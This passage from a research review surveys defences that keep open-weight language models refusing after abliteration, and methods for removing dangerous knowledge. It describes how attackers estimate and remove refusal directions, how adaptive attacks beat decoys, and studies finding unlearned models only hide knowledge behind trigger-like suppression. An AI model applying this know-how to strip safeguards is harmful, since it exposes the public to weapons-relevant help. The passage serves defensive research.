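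Xie and colleagues' bound for DSA avoids some of these problems. It holds for the removal of any K neurons and doesn't require them to fail independently. It also improves as refusal spreads, as a measure of redundancy should. But it holds only if the neurons' contributions add up without affecting one another, and in that case there would be little need for a bound. A developer could measure each neuron's contribution, add up the largest ones, and see how many someone would have to remove before the model stopped refusing.

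## Writing new neurons into the model

In the methods above, training determines which neurons take over refusal. A developer can instead pick a neuron and overwrite its weights to give it a new function. This can take minutes instead of hours because the rest of the model stays unchanged. But if refusal is harder to remove after such an edit, the edit may only have made the refusal mechanism harder to find, without making it stronger, and that protection ends once someone finds the mechanism.

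### Turning a weak neuron into a decoy

People who strip refusal from open-weight models mostly use public tools that estimate the refusal direction and remove it. In September 2026, Muhamed and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon introduced Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which is meant to make that estimate wrong. DDO adds a decoy signal to the residual stream. Like the refusal signal, the decoy is much larger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but it has no role in refusing. An attacker who compares the model's activations on the two sets of prompts then mostly finds the decoy, and removing it should leave the model able to refuse.

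The developer makes the edit as follows:

1. Estimate the refusal direction r in each chosen layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts.
2. In each of those layers, pick the neuron with the shortest writing vector, because it adds the least to the residual stream.
3. Point both of its reading weights along r, so that it responds to the refusal signal.
4. Point its writing vector along a new direction w, at right angles to r.

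The main version of DDO edits one neuron per layer in layers 6 to 14 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or about nine of the model's 458,752 neurons. This makes it nearly the opposite of distributed refusal.

### How the decoy responds to harmful requests

In the earlier notation for a neuron's weights, the edit sets g = βr, u = r and d = sw, where β and s are positive numbers. Let a stand for r · x, the strength of the refusal signal in the neuron's input. The activation is then

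gate(a) = silu(βa) × a = βa × sigmoid(βa) × a = βa² sigmoid(βa)

and the neuron adds s × gate(a) units of decoy to the residual stream. With β = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Refusal signal a | a² | sigmoid(a) | gate(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.95 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.00 | 35.9 |

Because a² is the same for 3 and −3, only the sigmoid differs between them. The ratio of the gate's value at a to its value at −a is e^(βa). For a = 3, this is about 20 with β = 1 and about 49 with β = 1.3, the setting for Llama 3.

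The gate's curve keeps the decoy from growing in direct proportion to the refusal signal. If the decoy were proportional, every request would have the same ratio of decoy to refusal, so both signals would lie along a single line, and an attacker who removed that line would remove refusal too. With the gate, the ratio rises from 0.7 at a = 1 to 2.9 at a = 3, so no single direction contains both signals for every request. When Muhamed and colleagues tested a proportional decoy on Llama 3, the model answered 92% of harmful requests after an attacker re-estimated the direction.

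### Training the decoy with four losses

The developer trains only the decoy directions w and searches for good values of β and s. All the model's other weights stay frozen. The training adds up four losses:

- The refusal loss is low when the model gives a suitable refusal to a harmful prompt.
- The retention loss is the KL divergence between the edited and original models' answers to harmless prompts.
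- The confusion loss simulates an attack. It estimates the refusal direction in the edited model, removes it, and measures the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the removal.
- The first-token loss compares the scores of the model's possible opening words. If the highest-scoring compliant opening, such as "Sure", has a score of 5 and the highest-scoring refusal has 3, the loss is 2. If the refusal scores higher, the loss is zero.

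The first-token loss prevents the model from beginning with "Sure, I'd be happy to" and switching to a refusal halfway through the sentence. Such a response would satisfy the other losses, but it can easily turn into a harmful answer.

Muhamed and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on Llama 3. The last column shows results on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as how to kill a process in Linux.

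| Version | Attack success after removing the estimated direction | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.1% | 94.8% |
| Full DDO | 1.8% | 91.6% |
| No confusion loss | 43.2% | 82.0% |
| No first-token loss | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| No retention loss | 22.4% | 86.4% |
| Random neurons instead of weak ones | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Random decoy directions, no training | 72.3% | 99.6% |

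Random directions at right angles to refusal hardly helped, so nearly all of the benefit came from training them.

### Choosing the layers

A decoy can also damage refusal. To see where this is likely, Muhamed and colleagues removed the refusal direction from one layer at a time and recorded the layers where this lowered the refusal rate by more than 10%. Llama 3 had eight such layers, between layers 8 and 31. They recommend putting decoys before these layers or near their start, to distort an attacker's measurements without disturbing refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, decoys among such layers reduced refusals of harmful requests from 93% to 68%, while decoys placed earlier left the rate at 93%.

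The developer also has to decide whether to replace the old neuron or add the decoy's weights to it. Replacing gives a cleaner decoy but loses whatever the neuron did before. Replacing worked better for GLM-4-9B, with an attack success rate of 2% compared with 48% for adding, but adding worked better for Mistral-7B, with 0% compared with 42% for replacing. Nobody has found a rule that predicts which is better, so the developer has to try both.

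### What the bound on overlap shows

DDO comes with a theorem about the direction that an attacker would find. The overlap between that direction and true refusal is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. Let D be the strength of the decoy in the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, S the strength of everything else in that difference, and R the part of S that is refusal. If the decoy is exactly at right angles to refusal and D is greater than S, then

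overlap ≤ R / (D − S)

For example, with D = 50, S = 10 and R = 4, the overlap is at most 0.1. A weaker decoy, with D = 15, would raise the limit to 0.8.

Even when the overlap is small, though, the attacker can still remove all of the refusal. Suppose the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is 3 units of refusal and 40 units of decoy. The attacker's direction then has an overlap of only 0.075 with refusal. But the difference is 40.1 units long in that direction, so removing it takes away all 3 units of refusal (0.075 × 40.1). This is true however strong the decoy is, because subtracting the whole average difference always leaves an average difference of zero where the attacker measured it.

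The theorem therefore can't explain by itself why DDO works. Muhamed and colleagues do describe the step from low overlap to low compliance as an assumption. A better explanation may be the confusion loss, which trains the decoys on the model's outputs after a simulated attack, and those outputs include the effects of later layers. This would also explain why random directions did so badly.

The theorem is more useful for thinking about attackers who remove several directions. Spreading a fixed decoy strength B evenly over k directions gives each one B/√k, so the developer must trade the number of decoys against their strength. A total of 50 gives one decoy of 50 or four of 25, and in the example above, using four raises the limit on overlap from 0.1 to 0.27. To create several decoys, the developer gives groups of neurons slightly different reading weights, because neurons that all read the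 same signal would produce decoys that rise and fall together.

The evidence for this trade-off is mixed. In one experiment, going from one reading direction to four raised attack success from 10% to 27% when the attacker removed a single direction, but lowered it from 5% to 2% when the attacker removed 16. In another test of a single reading direction, attack success was 39% instead of 5% when the attacker removed 16 directions, and 79% when the attacker removed 32, almost the same as the undefended model's 80%. The single decoy's results vary so much that the benefit of several weaker decoys is hard to judge.

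### DDO's results

Against the standard attack, which removes one estimated direction per layer, DDO worked well on all six model families in the main comparison:

| Model | After removal, no defence | After removal, DDO | Plain harmful requests, no defence | Plain harmful requests, DDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1% | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 5.0% |
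| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 0.0% | 40.6% | 5.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 2.0% | 26.1% | 0.3% |

Each training run takes about two minutes on one A100 graphics processor, while the trained defences in the comparison take one to 15 hours. The two minutes don't include the search for good settings, which for the main models took 15 runs each for replacing and adding, or about an hour in total. Llama 3's score on MMLU fell from 68.1% to 66.8%.

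DDO did much worse against an adaptive attacker who repeatedly estimates and removes directions. The version with eight groups of neurons had a worst-case attack success rate of 65%, compared with 58% for RepBend, the best trained defence. The undefended model's worst rate in the same test was 73%, so this version lowered it by only eight points. A version with separately tuned settings reached 75%.

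However, the attacker ends up with a lower-quality model. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10, the undefended model scored 7.47 and the DDO model 6.17, each at its worst attack success rate. DDO therefore seems to slow the attack and make the resulting model less useful, without preventing the attack.

Automated weight edits left the undefended model answering 88.7% of harmful requests. Under the same edits, the rate was 18% with DDO and 1.3% with RepBend. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training spreads refusal over many weights, whereas a direct edit is easier to locate. They tried several ways of finding and switching off the decoy neurons before removing the estimated direction, and attack success stayed between 4% and 17%. But they acknowledge that the edit in its default form leaves unusual weights that a detector could flag. They propose a way to disguise these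 weights, but none of the models they tested used it.

All of these results assume that the attacker doesn't retrain the model and doesn't have the original version. The second assumption is false for Llama 3, because Meta has already released the original. DDO makes more sense when a developer applies it before a model's first release.

DDO mostly hides refusal, since it leaves the original mechanism in place and misleads anyone looking for it. The fall in harmful answers to plain requests suggests that it can also strengthen refusal somewhat. Mistral's results are puzzling, though, because DDO made harmful answers much rarer but also cut the share of harmful prompts that got a stock refusal phrase from 58% to 18%. Many of Mistral's safe answers may be refusals in other words, or answers that are not useful.

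### Replacing the refusal signal with random aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, also tries to make the refusal direction harder to find, but changes the refusal signal itself instead of adding a decoy. The method edits the weight tables that write to the residual stream. If such a table would have produced an output y, the edited one produces

y − (r · y) r + (r · y) α

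where α is a random vector, the alias. An output with 4 units of refusal loses them and gets 4α instead. Later layers wouldn't recognize the alias as a reason to refuse, so the method also corrects the tables that read from the residual stream, to make their outputs match the original model's as closely as possible.

The gains were uneven. Truong measured them with a refusal score, which is higher the more refusal a model retains:

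| Model | Before removal, no defence | After removal, no defence | After removal, aliases | GSM8K accuracy, no defence | GSM8K accuracy, aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1 | −16.0 | −1.3 | 56.2% | 33.6% |

On Llama 3, aliases prevented about half of the loss, with only minor side effects. On Gemma 2 they prevented more of it, but the model still lost its preference for refusing, and it also lost two fifths of its accuracy on school mathematics. These scores don't measure how many harmful requests the models would answer, so they can't be compared directly with DDO's attack success rates.

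The modest gains make sense because the alias in each edited table grows in direct proportion to the old refusal signal, so harmful and harmless prompts still differ in a regular way. An attacker who compares the two kinds of prompt again can find much of the new signal. Truong reran the estimate on the edited models, so the scores already reflect this weakness. The method hides refusal without strengthening it, and Truong notes that hiding it is pointless if the attacker has the original weights.

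### Keeping an alarm switched on

A developer can also edit neurons so that the model always receives part of the signal it normally gets from a harmful request. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, do this with neurons that pass a series of statistical tests. (This is a different group from the one behind SN-Tune.) They count the two readings g · x and u · x as separate neurons, and keep a reading only if it meets three conditions:

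- Its average is higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.
- The difference is statistically significant after a correction for testing so many neurons at once.
- It stays fairly low on ordinary academic questions.

For the last condition, they compute

ρ = (average on academic questions − average on harmless prompts) / (average on harmful prompts − average on harmless prompts)

and discard the reading if ρ is above 0.5. Suppose a reading averages 2.0 on harmful prompts and 0.2 on harmless ones. If it averages 0.4 on academic questions, ρ is 0.11 and it stays. If it averages 1.6, ρ is 0.78 and it goes, because the model probably uses it for much more than safety. They rank the remaining readings by how reliably they separate harmful from harmless prompts, and take the top 1,000 or 2,500.

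The paper's title calls this "statistically certified", which is a bit misleading. The tests can show that a neuron responds to harmful prompts, but not that it helps the model refuse. The significance test may also exclude few neurons, since Zhao and colleagues report that nearly every neuron responds differently to the two sets of prompts.

The edit itself is simple. It sets the reading's weights to zero and adds a constant equal to its average on harmful prompts. The reading then has that value for every request, and a jailbreak can't lower it. These are the results for the permanent edit on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four kinds of jailbreak:

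| Version | Attack success | MT-Bench score | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.1% | 6.60 | 0% |
| 1,000 readings edited | 1.1% | 5.10 | 8.8% |
| 2,500 readings edited | 0.3% | 4.84 | 31.3% |
| 2,500 readings, only when a detector flags the request | 0.5% | 6.48 | 3.1% |

The detector version is clearly better, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the detector, as they could with any other filter. An open-weight developer could therefore rely only on the permanent edit, whose stronger form makes the model refuse nearly a third of ordinary questions.

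The tests selected better neurons than a linear classifier did. Holding the classifier's 10,811 readings constant on every request in Llama-3.1-8B gave an attack success rate of 0.1%, but the model refused half of the ordinary questions. With Tripwire's 1,000 readings held constant instead, the model was nearly as safe and refused 8.8% of the ordinary questions.

Tripwire makes the model more inclined to refuse anything, which is a crude way to strengthen refusal. It does nothing obvious to protect refusal from removal. The constants are the same on harmful and harmless prompts, so they cancel out when an attacker compares the two. For the same reason, the model can no longer use the edited readings to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues tested the method only against jailbreaks.

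### Switching off what favours compliance

A developer can also remove what opposes refusal instead of adding a signal for it. Eswar and colleagues did this, without training, when they compared selectors by how well each could make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse. When choosing which rows to remove, they gave lower scores to those that also favoured compliance on harmless prompts or that the model needs for ordinary text. For hate and crime, the edit removed 1% to 2% of the rows, or roughly 14,000 to 28,000.

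The edit made the models refuse harmful prompts, and they refused at most 8% of the matched harmless ones. But on OR-Bench-Hard, a much harder test of whether a model refuses too much, false refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, also fell by 22 to 34 percentage points.

The results were worse still for medical and legal requests. Far fewer rows clearly promoted compliance with these requests specifically, so the edit had to remove up to 10% of all rows to have much effect. At that point, GSM8K accuracy fell to zero and MMLU accuracy fell by about 45 points. Eswar and colleagues label the edited models as not for deployment. They suggest that a real safety edit would remove less and include some training afterwards to repair the damage.

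This method strengthens refusal, because the model becomes more likely to refuse and the edit conceals nothing. But Eswar and colleagues didn't test whether the new refusal would survive an attack. An attacker can't switch the deleted weights back on, because the released copy doesn't contain them, but may not need them if removing the refusal direction still works on the edited model.

### Locking neurons with a key

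Encrypted neurons don't need to be hidden, because an attacker who knows exactly which ones are locked still can't use them. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) encrypts the neurons that a model needs for a particular task, such as writing code. A hospital could download the whole model but receive only the key for medical questions.

To choose the neurons, they score each one by

score = importance for this task − λ × its highest importance for any other task

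where importance is the neuron's average activation. With λ = 0.5, a neuron with an importance of 0.9 for code and 0.2 for medicine scores 0.8 for code. If its importance for medicine were 0.8, it would score only 0.5. They give each group of neurons its own key and encrypt both the reading and the writing weights. If two tasks share a neuron, permission for either task unlocks it. The user's software deletes any neurons it can't decrypt, since their scrambled weights would otherwise ruin the model's output.

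Accuracy on locked tasks fell below 25%, while accuracy on permitted tasks dropped by less than 2%. When code was locked, the model's accuracy at generating malicious code fell from 59% to 15%. The developer can change what a user may do by sending a new key of a few bytes instead of another copy of the model.

This method makes the model lose an ability instead of declining to use it, so it differs from both stronger refusal and hidden refusal. It is also much less precise than refusal. A model whose coding ability is locked can't write spreadsheet macros any more than it can write malware. Choosing neurons by average activation is another weak point, since that approach did badly when Eswar and colleagues compared selection methods. If the selection misses neurons that the task depends on, encryption won't protect them.

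The encryption also protects the weights only until someone unlocks them. Wang and colleagues show that users can't gain a locked ability by pooling keys for other tasks, but a user with the right key could publish the decrypted model. Their threat model covers unauthorized use and the extraction of training data, but not an attacker who trains the unlocked part of the model to do the locked task. For knowledge that no user should have, such as how to make a biological weapon, the developer has no reason to keep a key and could delete the neurons before release.

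## Removing the neurons that hold dangerous knowledge

Refusal training is meant to keep a model from using its dangerous knowledge, but it leaves that knowledge in place. A developer could instead remove the knowledge before release, so that someone who strips out the refusal still can't get it from the model. Researchers call this unlearning when it is done after training. Removing knowledge only helps with harms that depend on specialised knowledge, such as making a virus more dangerous, and not with harms such as threatening letters, which a model can write without any rare facts.

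### Pruning neurons after training

The most direct approach is to find the neurons that hold the knowledge and delete them. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried this with the ability to write computer code, which they chose as a powerful skill that is fairly safe to study. They gave each feed-forward neuron the score

score = average |activation| on code / (average |activation| on other text + ε)

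where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.8 on code and 0.2 on other text scores about 4. A neuron that averages 0.8 on both scores about 1. They set all the weights of the top 2% to zero, recomputed the scores, and repeated this up to 50 times. Recomputing matters because other neurons sometimes take over the work of the deleted ones.

In OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, removing enough neurons to cut accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. Limiting the general loss to 5% meant that accuracy on code fell by only about 35%. Neither result is good enough for a developer, because the first model is much worse overall and the second still has most of its coding skill. Removing skill in Python while keeping it in other programming languages was even harder.

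Deleting neurons that hold dangerous knowledge can also damage harmless knowledge, because some neurons serve several purposes. For example, the neuron that adds "John" does so for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel author, so deleting it to make a model worse at hacking would also make it worse at answering questions about the Bible. A single fact is also spread across many neurons. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on Shone and Dunlap's work, says that deleting a fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. A field like virology has many thousands of facts, and many of the neurons that hold them will have other uses.

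Some of the damage may be due to scoring by average activation, which was a poor way to choose rows when Eswar and colleagues compared selection methods. A better method might remove the same skill with less damage.

Pochinkov and Schoots found that OPT and Galactica, which were trained with dropout, were easier to prune selectively than Pythia, which wasn't. They had expected the opposite, because they thought dropout would make a model more redundant. Xie and colleagues rely on dropout to spread refusal over more neurons. The result is only weak evidence against that approach, since the older models differ in many other ways, but it is a reason to measure how widely refusal is spread instead of assuming that dropout spreads it.

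### Models that only seem to have forgotten

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model to do badly on a collection of dangerous text while keeping its performance on ordinary text, rather than deleting anything. Researchers then usually test the model on WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that guesses gets about 25%, so a score near that looks like success.

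In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning for the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 凤凰网, the study covered 23 unlearned models and used two versions of the same 1,987 questions. In the usual version, the model picks a letter, and some of the models scored close to 25%. In the other version, there are no letters, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer. In that version, 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

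The neurons suggested that this happens in two ways. Some methods block the answer before the model outputs it. These include gradient ascent, which trains a model to assign the dangerous text a lower probability, two related methods called NPO and SimNPO, and TAR, which was designed to resist retraining. In these models, the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers, and then the last layers suppressed it. Neurons that are active on nearly all text had become 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active with TAR.

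Other methods seem to install something like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Here the trigger is text about cybersecurity, which disrupts the model's calculations. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test belonged to this group, so a very low score may mean only that the trigger works well, not that the model has forgotten the knowledge.

The most convincing evidence is that small changes brought answers back. In several of the models, each with about 460,000 neurons, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. If deleting one fact usually takes at least 44 neurons, a few dozen are unlikely to have held all the missing facts. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the activations for cybersecurity questions in a common direction. Undoing that shift raised the share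 of questions with the right answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or a trigger may have lowered their scores on both tests. The study doesn't establish which. Recognising the right answer among four is much easier than planning an attack, so the results don't show how capable the models would be with their answers restored.

Other work supports the general finding. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after unlearning and found that they were almost the same in the first two thirds of the layers, with a sharp change only near the end. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains mathematically how this can happen. It treats the secret as a variable S and derives an upper limit on how much the output reveals about S and a lower limit on how much the activations still contain about it. The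 upper limit can be tiny if the final step from activations to words ignores S, but the lower limit doesn't depend on that step. Training can therefore reduce what a model reveals to almost nothing without erasing what it has stored.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger had shown something similar by testing models' behavior. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy on these other facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网.

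Users can sometimes recover removed knowledge without access to the model's weights. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft and UMass recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. Microsoft Research's post *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) says they did this by changing the questions and choosing prompts strategically.

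### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

If unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from a model's outputs but not from its weights, a new model trained only on those outputs might not acquire it. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). Distillation trains a *student* model to match the output probabilities of a *teacher*. When the teacher has undergone unlearning and the student starts from random weights, the student picks up the teacher's general abilities but has no access to knowledge that remains only in the teacher's weights.

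Training a student model from scratch takes a lot of compute. An alternative that takes less is to add random noise to the unlearned model's weights, which damages the hidden knowledge along with everything else, and then use distillation to repair the general abilities. More noise makes the removal harder to undo but requires more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the result resisted retraining about as well as a model trained only on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% of the compute, which is still a lot for a large model. The method also depends on how well the dangerous knowledge is kept out of the teacher's outputs, because the student will learn any facts that appear in the training examples.

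### Deciding in advance where the knowledge goes

Pruning damages a model's other abilities because ordinary training does not keep dangerous knowledge in separate neurons. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls where that knowledge is stored during training. The developer reserves some of the model's parameters for the dangerous topic, lets text on that topic update only those parameters, and deletes them after training.

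Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version called selective gradient masking through Anthropic's fellowship programme. In every layer they reserve one attention head and 64 feed-forward neurons. They then sort the training text into three groups:

| Text | Reserved parameters while reading | What the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly on the dangerous topic | On | Only the reserved parameters |
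| Clearly harmless | Off | Only the other parameters |
| Unsorted | On | All parameters |

For text on the dangerous topic, the model computes gradients as usual, and the method then replaces some of them with zeros:

gradient = (gradient for reserved parameters, 0 for all others)

Suppose a passage about viruses gives a gradient of 0.4 for a reserved weight and 0.7 for an ordinary one. The training step keeps the 0.4 but replaces the 0.7 with 0, so the passage doesn't change the ordinary weight, even though the model used that weight to read it.

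Switching off the reserved parameters for harmless text addresses the problem of shared neurons. If they stayed on, the model might start using them for ordinary writing too, and deleting them later would cause the same kind of damage as pruning. Switching them off means the rest of the model has to learn to process harmless text without them.

Cloud and colleagues' original version blocked gradients at the activations instead of the weights, and only in some layers. This let dangerous text keep changing the writing vectors of ordinary neurons. It also interfered with the gradients of parameters that the text was supposed to update. Blocking the weight updates directly, in every layer, avoids both problems.

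### When the labels are wrong

No classifier finds every dangerous document, so some will end up in the unsorted group and can change any parameter. Cloud and colleagues had predicted that most of the knowledge in these documents would still go to the reserved neurons, an effect they called absorption. Once those neurons are good at predicting text on a topic, they contribute much of the model's output on any text about it, so they also receive much of the training update.

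Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish playing the part of the dangerous knowledge. They trained a model with 64 million parameters and left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unsorted. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

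965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A filter that missed the same text would have let all of it into training, which counts as 100% leakage. The leakage also fell as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. To check that absorption was the reason, the researchers looked at which parameters received the strongest gradients when nothing was blocked, and found that Spanish text mostly changed the reserved ones.

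### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

In the more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for the knowledge to be removed, which was biology and made up about 3.7% of the text. They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. A weak filter removed the articles labelled as biology, and a strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

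At any given level of general ability, the model with deleted parameters was worse at biology than either filtered model. It kept more of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered model did. However, training it to the same general ability took 5% to 6% more compute.

They also retrained each model on biology and measured how much text it took to restore the original level. For comparison they included RMU, a well-known unlearning method that works by fine-tuning a finished model:

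| How the biology was removed | Biology text needed to restore it | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens | 50 |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens | 325 |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens | 350 |

The training set had roughly 137 million tokens of biology. Restoring the deleted knowledge took about two thirds of that amount, which is close to teaching the subject again. Restoring it after RMU took less than a tenth.

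The masked model had slightly less general ability, which could have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues checked this by retraining filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the masked model's level of ability. In the later stages, the masked model relearned at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one. So masking seems roughly as hard to undo as filtering, and its advantage is that it tolerates bad labels.

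All of these models are tiny by current standards, and too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP. So Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, and used Spanish and ordinary biology instead of dangerous topics.

### Removable modules

A follow-up from July 2026, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, tested larger models. It describes GRAM, a method the company AE Studio developed in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM adds new neurons to every layer, instead of reserving some of the existing ones, and divides them into modules, one for each dangerous topic. The experiments had four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Each module can be on or off, so a single training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

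Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the topic and didn't reduce general performance. The remaining model resisted retraining about as well as a model trained on filtered data. This held at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the difference between a model with a module and one without it grew with size. A developer could therefore release the weights without the virology module and keep the full model on its own servers for vetted laboratories. The experiments measured only text prediction, and Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

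Both methods require the developer to plan the removal before training starts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents REX, a method intended to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. REX adds new experts, moves the dangerous knowledge into them, and then deletes them. Gradient masking alone isn't enough, because it controls where new knowledge goes but doesn't affect knowledge already stored in the old experts. With masking alone, the model still had a WMDP score of 68.4% after the deletion.

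REX therefore also trains the old experts to forget and steers dangerous text toward the new ones. After the deletion, 30.5 to 36.6 points of the score on WMDP's biology questions still remained, and a separate cleanup had to remove them. How long the removal lasts may depend a lot on that cleanup, because it acts on a finished model, as the unlearning methods do.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

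The simplest way to keep a model from knowing something is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien and colleagues did this with text about biological threats for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models with safeguards added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a similar experiment from the same month that filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

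The difficulty is deciding what to remove. Shilov and colleagues point out that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98 of every 100 dangerous documents but also flagged about 125 harmless ones (a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%). This removed over 8% of the training data. A looser filter keeps more useful text but lets more dangerous text through.

Even so, leading developers increasingly filter their training data, as Shilov and colleagues note. OpenAI, for example, filtered hazardous biosecurity content from the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, according to their 2025 model card. Filtering probably works better for a subject like virology, where an attacker needs specific facts that rarely come up elsewhere, than for hacking. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and reasoning about how software behaves, which a developer would not want to remove from a model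 that people use to write code.

Some dangerous abilities may overlap so much with general knowledge that no method can separate them. Anthropic calls this problem entanglement, and it affects GRAM as much as filtering.

### How the knowledge can return, and who else loses it

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information from a document or search tool, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of theirs. Such a model can therefore be a capable assistant to someone reading a good textbook on the subject, but it gives someone without such a source much less help than a model with the knowledge would.

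Retraining also restores the removed knowledge eventually. This took 92 million tokens of biology text for the small Wikipedia model, and plenty of such text is public. Detailed text about making weapons is much harder to find, so the removal is probably more durable for the knowledge that matters most.

Removing dangerous knowledge also makes the model less capable for harmless users. After the weak filter removed only biology articles from Wikipedia, the model also became worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model without hacking skills is less useful to people who look for flaws in their own software.

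A model that has had knowledge removed may give a wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. Shone and Dunlap disabled the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. According to 凤凰网, the model then named Borges, another famous Latin American writer, rather than García Márquez. A doctor who asks a model about a subject that its developer has removed could get an equally plausible wrong answer.

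### Making the answers unreliable once refusal is gone

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that someone will succeed in removing refusal from an open-weight model, and leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. The released model refuses dangerous questions as usual. If refusal is removed, the model answers them fluently and confidently, but by design its answers often contain a critical mistake. Nothing marks the mistakes, so a person would have to check every detail before relying on an answer.

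The training resembles the methods that switch off safety neurons, because it also runs the model in a damaged state. The difference is in what the model learns to do there. The developer simulates the removal of refusal and trains a low-rank correction to the feed-forward weights in the middle layers, using the loss

loss = decoy loss with refusal removed + refusal loss in the normal state + 2 × divergence on harmless prompts

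The decoy loss trains the damaged model to give a prepared answer with one critical error. The other two terms keep the normal model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones as it did before. In a second stage, the developer collects 16 answers to each dangerous prompt from the damaged model, uses a judge model to sort them into flawed and usable, and applies DPO to make the flawed ones more likely. Both stages are necessary. On Qwen3-14B, the second stage alone produced flawed answers only 4.7% of the time.

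Russinovich used a harmless marker phrase to test whether a model can learn to behave differently once its refusal is removed. A model that learned the phrase while the removal was simulated used it in 0.55% of its answers before the actual removal and 99.98% after. A model that learned the phrase in the ordinary way used it in 78.31% of its answers before the removal and 0.14% after. Simulating the removal during training is therefore essential, since behaviour learned normally may disappear along with the model's refusal.

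The main results cover chemical and biological hazards. GPT-4.1 checked each answer for a fatal flaw, an error that makes the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why.

| Model, after removal of refusal | Flawed answers, no defence | Flawed answers, Fool's Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% |
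| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14% | 20% |

All eight models except Qwen3.5-9B met the targets that Russinovich had set in advance. The figure for gpt-oss-20b is less impressive than it looks, because nearly half of its answers were flawed without any defence.

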